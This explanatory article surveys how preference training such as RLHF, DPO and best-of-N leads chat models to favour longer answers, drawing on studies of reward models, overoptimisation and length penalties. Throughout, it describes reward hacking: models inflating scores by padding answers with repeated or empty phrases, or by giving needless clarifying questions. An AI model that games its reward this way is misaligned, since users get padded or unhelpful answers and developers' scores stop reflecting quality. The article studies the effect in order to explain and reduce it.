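# How preference training rewards length, complexity and short empty replies in chat models

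## Preference training and what it optimises

In preference training, developers adjust a chat model towards the kind of answer that people choose over the alternatives. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. People cannot judge every answer produced during training, so developers fit a second model to a sample of choices made by people or by an AI judge. They then train the chat model to score highly on this second model, whose scores only partly match human judgement.

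Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One reply is six minutes in boiling water for a large egg, then a minute under the cold tap to stop the cooking. A second, padded reply gives the same time somewhere in four paragraphs about egg proteins, the choice of pan and the history of the egg timer. A third reply is only "Could you clarify what you mean?", which doesn't help the user because the question was already clear.

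Most people would rank the plain instruction first, but a learned score can put either of the bad replies first. If the score rises with length, the padded reply may rank first. The clarifying question, the shortest of the three, may rank first if the score falls with length, perhaps because a developer overcorrected for padding.

### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. It produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and a person or a judging model marks the better one. The labelled pairs are the preference data. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The comparisons for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, covered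 33,000 prompts.

The next step turns choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

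Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these chances the same, so comparisons can only show the difference between scores. A score of 7 has no meaning by itself, and no number of comparisons can show that both answers to a prompt were poor.

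Developers make a reward model by altering a language model to output one such score instead of text. They typically replace its final layer with a small one that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that score. Training then minimises −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the preference data, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

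Liu and colleagues describe a simplified version of this fitting, in which the language model's internal features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them. The fitting is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. Any feature, such as length, can gain weight if it tends to differ between winners and losers, even if it wasn't the reason for the choice.

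### The objective and its optimum

The chat model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution π over answers y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers resembling the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable for answers that differ from them. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

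This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives to an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, we can rearrange the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so this choice of π maximises the objective.

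In an invented example for the egg question, the reference model gives the plain instruction 70% of the time, the padded reply 25% and the clarifying question 5%, and their scores are 1, 1.5 and 0. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the plain instruction 62% of the time and the padded reply 36%. With β at 0.25, those figures become 27% and 72%, because a lower β gives the same half-point difference in score more weight. At its optimum, preference training only reweights replies the model could already produce, so a reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

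### Four ways to use the signal

Training methods approach this optimum by different routes, and one common method does no training at all.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of answers that score better than a second learned network predicted. It clips each update so that the policy cannot change much in one step.
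- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so a padded reply gains probability whenever it outscores its siblings.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the optimum around, so that it expresses the score through the policy's own probabilities. Z(x) cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, and the policy can then learn from the labelled pairs directly.
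- **Best-of-N** leaves the model as it is. It samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but labels that favour longer answers still influence the policy. Use of the KL penalty also varies. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models, which train largely on problems with checkable answers, no longer use it.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

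Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising the score that training optimises without achieving the goal the score stands for, or at that goal's expense. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place verbosity in what they consider the most common class of reward hacking, in which a model amplifies surface traits that accompany high scores but do not cause success at the task.

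Formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as a trained policy earning less true reward than the policy it started from. A model whose answers became more accurate but also twice as long may well earn more true reward than before, so its training would not count as reward hacking, even though some of its score came from the extra words.

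Overoptimisation is training against a fixed, imperfect score beyond the point where true quality stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. When they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the result at 60,000.

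Random error alone would not obviously explain the fall. If a small model's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, picking high scorers would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than it raised the small model's score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other shape or something else causes the fall. A score that is systematically wrong about certain kinds of answer, such as long ones, would be consistent with this. The KL penalty did not help much in their reinforcement-learning runs. It had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with the penalty as without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

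### Three faults and what more data does for them

The phrase "reward overfitting" often covers three different faults. The reward model may have fitted chance patterns in a small sample, the labels may really favour the wrong attribute, or training may have optimised the policy too far against an imperfect score. Collecting more comparisons properly fixes only the first, though it is the natural response to all three.

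Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a small example of such an accident. Answer A has a true score of one, and answers B and C have true scores of zero. People compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favours C with probability 0.27. If it does, no other comparison in the data corrects the error, and the training loss keeps falling as C's score rises above A's without limit. A policy trained on these scores learns to choose C. More data fixes this if the mix of pairs stays fixed, because the estimated scores converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. That condition matters for chat models because a rare kind of reply, such as a request for clarification, may appear in only a handful of pairs even in a large dataset.

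Zhu and colleagues trace both overfitting and overoptimisation to this thin coverage, but their example assumes labels that are right on average. If hurried annotators instead pick the longer answer whenever two answers look about equally good, the same convergence result means that the fitted scores converge on the annotators' preferences, including their preference for length. Ten times as many labels from the same annotators would give a more precise estimate of the mistaken preference. A held-out test set would not expose the problem either, because its labels have the same bias.

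Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only if the comparisons were new. Four passes over the same data changed nothing, while one pass over four times as much data helped substantially.

The returns diminish very fast, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed in training. When log M is the smaller term, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, which, ignoring constants, means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The useful amount of divergence grows only with log M. They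 tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-of-log curve fitted the best gold scores closely. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels so that about a third differed from the gold model's preference, and the trend held. But those errors were random, so they cancel out over many comparisons, unlike a consistent bias towards long answers. Neither experiment tests such a bias, because in both the labels come from the same gold model that later measures quality.

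### Length and verbosity

A longer answer can hold more information, and a request for a proof or a travel itinerary needs more words than a simple question, so length is not a fault in itself. Verbosity is length beyond what the prompt calls for. Length bias is the effect of an answer's length on its score when the content is equally good, and it can favour longer or shorter answers.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of replies from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chat models, that shows how hard it is to tell from a label why a user preferred one reply. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", which was some years out of date. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added a sentence advising the user to check recent sources because political positions can change. The user reasonably preferred GPT-4's answer, which was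 correct. It was also 33 words long, compared with two for the other reply, and more than half of those words were the advice. The label records only which answer the user preferred, not whether the correct name or the extra sentence was the reason.

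## How reward models come to score length instead of quality

A single ambiguous label like the one from PRISM does little harm, but over thousands of labels, even a slight tendency for longer answers to win can shape what the reward model learns. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this effect from the labels through the reward model to the trained policy. Researchers already knew that answers get longer during RLHF, but had largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO.

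The study used three preference datasets, each labelled in a different way. WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, labelled without human judgment. A language model wrote both replies under different instructions, and the instructions determined which reply was labelled worse. For example, the prompt for the worse reply might include "generate unhelpful outputs". For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy against it. They built all of these on Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

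### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

Always picking the longer answer identifies the preferred one 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. A rate of 50% would mean no imbalance. Annotators' taste for long answers can't explain the RLCD figure, the highest of the three, because RLCD labels answers by whether the model was instructed to be helpful. Presumably a model writes more when it tries to be helpful than when it is instructed not to be.

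The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight, so differences between prompts could not produce it. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

To compare these correlations with the labels, we can convert them to the probability that the longer of two answers gets the higher score. If length and score follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This gives roughly 76%, 69% and 73%, compared with 56%, 60% and 63% in the labels. Even a well-fitted reward model would show some gap, because individual choices are noisy and a fitted score averages out the noise. If annotators cared weakly about length and about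 nothing else, they would choose the longer answer only a little more than half the time, yet the ideal score would always rise with length. The strong correlations therefore don't by themselves prove that the reward models gave length more weight than the annotators did.

The reward models had learned little besides length. On held-out pairs, they matched the preference label 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. The WebGPT model beat the rule of picking the longer answer by only about six points. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

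### The easy examples

To find out why length came to dominate, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for five passes over the data and recorded its margin on each pair of answers after every pass except the first. The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, so a large margin means a confident prediction, which is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

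For most pairs, the average margin between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers stayed near zero, even after several passes through the data. Only a small minority had large margins. Grouping all the pairs by margin showed that the more strongly the model favored the chosen answer, the more often that answer was the longer one. When the model strongly favored the rejected answer, that answer was usually the longer one. The pattern was strongest in the WebGPT data.

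Singhal and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns too much from a small set of easy pairs in which length happens to predict the preferred reply. The logistic regression in the previous section helps explain how this could happen. A factual error in one pair and a missing step in another share little that a small model can detect, so training on the first pair hardly helps with the second. Length is easy to detect in every pair, and even a slight imbalance keeps pushing its weight in the same direction.

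Leaving out the easy pairs weakened the correlation with length but did not remove it. When Singhal and colleagues trained on just the low-confidence pairs, about half the data, the correlation on WebGPT fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also dropped, from 70% to 59.5%. In another run they instead removed the pairs in the middle of the distribution, which the model had not learned, and the margins on the remaining pairs spread out in much the same shape as before. They take this as a hint that training on the remaining pairs also leads a model to follow length, though they did not report measuring that link.

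### How much of the gain came from length

PPO raised the reward scores on all three datasets and also made the answers longer. Before PPO, the WebGPT model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence on muscle memory and posture. After PPO, it gave a long paragraph on muscle control, discomfort, safety and medical conditions, with the conclusion that staying in bed was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

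Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how far scores would have risen if answers had stayed the same length. Their measure, non-length reward gain, takes three steps:

1. Sort the answers from before and after PPO into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)
2. In each group, subtract the average score before PPO from the average score after it.
3. Average these differences, weighting each group by the number of answers in it from both models together.

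Suppose short answers score 1.0 before training and 1.1 after it, while long answers go from 2.0 to 2.1. Training also raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each group the gain is only 0.1, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from the shift from short to long answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
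|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer matches the label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model matches the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

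On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in score came from writing longer answers. Length explained much less of the improvement on Stack, but the starting model there already wrote answers close to the length limit, so PPO could gain little by lengthening them. The WebGPT figure also has a weakness, because answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length and few length groups held enough of both to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. For these policies, the share of the improvement not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

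The measure splits up the reward model's score, which is not the same as quality. If a longer answer is better because it explains more, the measure still attributes the improvement to length.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls steadily on either side. They kept the KL penalty and trained with PPO as before. They then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are built on OpenAI models, to choose between them.

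On WebGPT, the simulated annotators preferred the model trained on length to the starting model 56% of the time, and preferred the model trained on the learned reward to the starting model 58% of the time. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. A win rate of 58% over the starting model is therefore poor evidence that a reward model measures anything about quality beyond length.

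To test whether the simulated annotators simply preferred long answers, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD gave a similar result. Only on Stack did picking the longest answer do nearly as well as training. The length reward must therefore have changed more than the word count.

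The KL penalty seems to account for part of this. Without it, the length-trained model wrote much longer answers, 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the starting model would rarely write repetitive text, which is an easy way to add length. The penalty would therefore discourage repetition, and the policy would have to reach the target with more plausible and descriptive sentences. They did not measure repetition directly, but Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, credit the study with showing that models pad answers with repeated statements and empty phrases. The length-only experiment suggests that some of the added text made the answers more appealing, at least to simulated annotators.

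### Attempts to break the link

Two side experiments suggest that the preference signal, rather than PPO, drives the growth in length. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell slightly with length (correlation about −0.3), and PPO against that model did not lengthen answers.

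Researchers also tried changing the training itself. In the PPO stage, they strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled rewards, deducted reward for length, or left the longest answers out of the updates. They also altered the preference data. Length balancing discards pairs until the chosen answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Random pairing adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to some other prompt, which rewards relevance regardless of length.

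The table shows the average token count and the win rate against standard PPO for each change. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Triple KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
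| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Longest answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length-balanced data | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

None of the changes to PPO beat the standard version, and every one that converged still gave longer answers than the starting model. With the length penalty, PPO did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack, as one would expect if it had been raising the reward mainly by making answers longer.

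Changing the preference data had larger effects, though they varied by dataset. On Stack, balancing the pairs so that they no longer favoured longer answers overall removed the correlation between reward and length (−0.09). PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and these beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time, even though the balanced reward model was less accurate on held-out labels (62% against 70%). On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the reward model had learned little from those labels besides length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

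Random pairing was the only data change that weakened the correlation between reward and length without lowering accuracy. On WebGPT, it cut the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose by a point. But the policies trained with it gave answers that were no shorter on Stack and longer on RLCD, so a lower correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter answers after training.

### Whether longer answers deserve to win

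People may prefer longer answers because those answers are better. In one of the study's samples, the starting WebGPT model was asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, and it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and discussed the other options for a paragraph. An annotator who preferred the second answer would have chosen an answer that was both longer and correct.

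Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, and their experiments cannot show how much of the preference for it is a mistake. Measuring that would require pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths. On WebGPT, halving the correlation between reward and length did not reduce the reward model's accuracy, which suggests that annotators' good reasons for preferring fuller answers did not justify the whole correlation. However, the added pairs may have improved the model's judgement in some other way. The Stack result is harder to reconcile with the view that the preference for length is legitimate, because the shorter answers won, but the judges were simulated and the result held on only one dataset.

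Later experiments with experts show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare AI-written legal documents produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers usually preferred the better document, but it was also usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents is associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. The researchers decline to call this a bias, because careful legal work covers edge cases and so tends to be long.

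How much people value length also depends on the conversation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length counted for more in people's ratings when the prompt was longer, which makes sense if long prompts ask for more. Length also counted for more when the topic was controversial, while relevance to the prompt counted for less, which is harder to defend as a preference for fuller answers.

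The preference for longer answers looks riskier in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that answers with higher preference scores tended to get worse ratings on safety-critical criteria. But a reward model that ignores length altogether can also go wrong, because the extra words are sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

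### What newer reward models change

The pattern also appears in reward models built after 2023. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families on conversations from OpenAssistant, an open dataset. The chosen answer was the longer one in 59.78% of their test pairs, close to the figure for Stack. The reward models matched between 56% and 64% of the labels. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", so that the models could no longer see the question, five of the six became slightly more accurate.

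A reward model can tell a coherent answer from a garbled one without seeing the question, so length need not explain all of that accuracy. But Cai and colleagues found that scores rose almost linearly with length, with or without the real prompt. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the test pairs so that the better answer was longer in only half of them, most of the models reached an accuracy of 60% at most. The same models performed at chance when they had to pick which of two answers obeyed an explicit length limit, which suggests that their scores followed length regardless of the length the user had asked for.

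Other kinds of reward also favor length. Wang and colleagues describe a length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, in which longer steps earn higher scores even when the logic is the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* points to a related effect in training with rubrics, where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. In one study of such training, by Mahmoud and colleagues, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require something to be present. Longer answers satisfied more of these criteria, but length showed no such link with criteria that require something to be absent. An answer that mentions more things meets more requirements, so this effect can arise even if no annotator prefers long answers.

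However, the direction of the bias has become less predictable. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once the researchers padded it. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalised the padded answers instead.

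Training against a recent reward model can also bring gains that length doesn't explain. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 chat prompts, using PPO with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and no KL penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 open-ended instructions, the median answer grew from 668 tokens to 729, a small rise compared with the doubling on WebGPT. But the answers were already long before training, because an untrained base model tends to ramble. Versions of the same model that Yin and colleagues trained on questions with checkable answers wrote only about 440 tokens.

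An AI judge preferred the chat-trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 68.8% of the time. A statistical correction for length lowered this to 61.2%, so length inflated the result. But the version trained on mathematics with a rule-based checker reached only 29.9% after the same correction, which leaves most of the chat-trained model's lead over it unexplained by length. The training prompts also affected answer length. When Yin and colleagues used the same reward model but trained on mathematics problems, the median AlpacaEval answer shrank to 400 tokens.

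## How optimisation enlarges a small preference for length

On WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, yet PPO more than doubled the average answer length. The formula for the optimal policy shows how such a small preference in the labels can lead a model to favour length in nearly every answer.

### From 56% to 99%

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally good but of different lengths, and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Annotators prefer the longer one 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

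ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r / β), so its odds of giving the longer answer are exp(0.23 / β) to 1.

| β | Odds of the longer answer | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 97.5 to 1 | 99% |

With β at 1, the policy gives the longer answer as often as the annotators chose it, but with β at 0.05, the 44% who would have preferred the shorter answer almost never get it. This is because the objective rewards a high expected score and gives no extra reward for matching the spread of opinion in the labels. Moving from half long answers to all long answers raises the expected score by about 0.11. The KL divergence between those two policies is ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is only 0.03 when β is 0.05.

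The example understates the problem because the share of longer answers can't exceed 100%, while real answers can keep getting longer. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, and every extra 20 tokens adds 0.23 to the score. The optimal policy then raises the mean by 0.23/β standard deviations, to about 105 tokens when β is 1 and 192 when β is 0.05. The reference model would almost never write a 192-token answer, so the reward model was probably never trained on one.

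In other ways the example overstates the effect of length. Some of the 55.7% may reflect longer answers that were better. Answers also differ in content, and a factual error that lowers the reward by a full point outweighs a 0.23 bonus for length at any β, so length matters most when two answers are otherwise close. The bonus also varies from prompt to prompt, and a fitted reward model may learn a larger or smaller one.

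Training may also stop well short of the optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest score any method could reach at a given KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it. They also proved that the harm from optimising an imperfect score in place of the true one grows exponentially with the error in the score and with 1/β. In the two-answer example, the error is 0.23 and the odds in the table grow in this way.

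### Why the gold score turns down

The example treats the bias as a fixed bonus, which explains why answers get longer but not why they eventually get worse. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate one likely reason the gold score fell after its early rise. Suppose longer answers are always better in the preference data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues also report that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimised policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

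They also describe a milder case, in which length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information, which neither improves nor reduces its true quality.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with d × (a − b × log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The best-of-N formula has d in place of log d, and a and b take different values for the two methods. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The gold score therefore declines more slowly under reinforcement learning, which gives developers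 more leeway if they stop training after the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline started later and was more gradual. A larger policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The two methods also use up divergence at very different rates. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence as

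KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 10 for N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, each time starting from the result of the last step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It needs far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

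In the two-answer example, where the short and long answers are equally likely, best-of-N returns the longer answer unless all N samples are short. The longer answer's share is therefore 1 − 0.5^N, which is 75% for N = 2 and more than 99% for N = 7. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. A gap of 0.001 would produce the same shares, whereas under a KL penalty such a small gap would have almost no effect.

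Best-of-N can't return anything longer than its longest sample. But in reinforcement learning, once long answers become common, the policy begins to sample still longer ones, which training can then reinforce. On WebGPT, answers after PPO were much longer than the longest of eight samples from the starting model.

### Why DPO lengthens answers too

DPO trains no reward model and samples no new answers during training, so it might seem safe from this process. But it has the same optimum. For a labelled pair with winner w and loser l, its loss is

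−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The quantity β log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the score, and researchers call it the implicit reward. To express a gap of 0.23 with β at 0.05, the policy has to raise the odds of the longer answer by a factor of 97.5. The table above therefore applies to DPO as well.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using two datasets of human comparisons. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) consists of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR consists of short summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 on HH and 37.9 against 35.2 on TL;DR. Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters,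 with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. These answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything annotators had compared. Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

The implicit reward showed little or no relation to length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy had written itself. A developer who checked only the training pairs would therefore have seen little sign of the problem.

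The DPO loss allows this because it compares only the answers in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible answers. Of the first two, one annotator prefers the first and another prefers the second. Nobody sees the third. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely minimises the loss, even one that gives almost all its probability to the third. In real language, nearly every possible answer is missing from the data, like the third. The loss doesn't determine how likely these answers become. Their probability depends on how the network generalises, and "longer is better" is an easy rule to generalise.

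### Charging for length inside DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge α for each token in the original objective, so that training maximises

expected reward − α × expected length − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the earlier objective with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y), where |y| is the number of tokens. The optimum changes accordingly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x)

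Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x) + α|y|

The Z(x) terms cancel as they do in ordinary DPO, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] + α|w| − α|l| )

The policy learns less from a pair when the winner is longer, because the extra terms already account for part of the win, and more when the winner is shorter. At the start of training, when π equals π_ref, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With α at 0.01, the weight is 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. In the two-answer example, the same α would cancel the gap of 0.23 if the longer answer had 23 extra tokens.

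The length penalty brought average answer lengths close to those of the starting model on both datasets. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the ones annotators preferred. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, it is fairer to compare models whose answers are about the same length. Models trained with the penalty and a low β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR.

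Those models had also moved further from the reference model than ordinary models with answers of the same length. Limiting KL divergence is therefore an imprecise way to limit length, because it also restricts changes that improve the answers.

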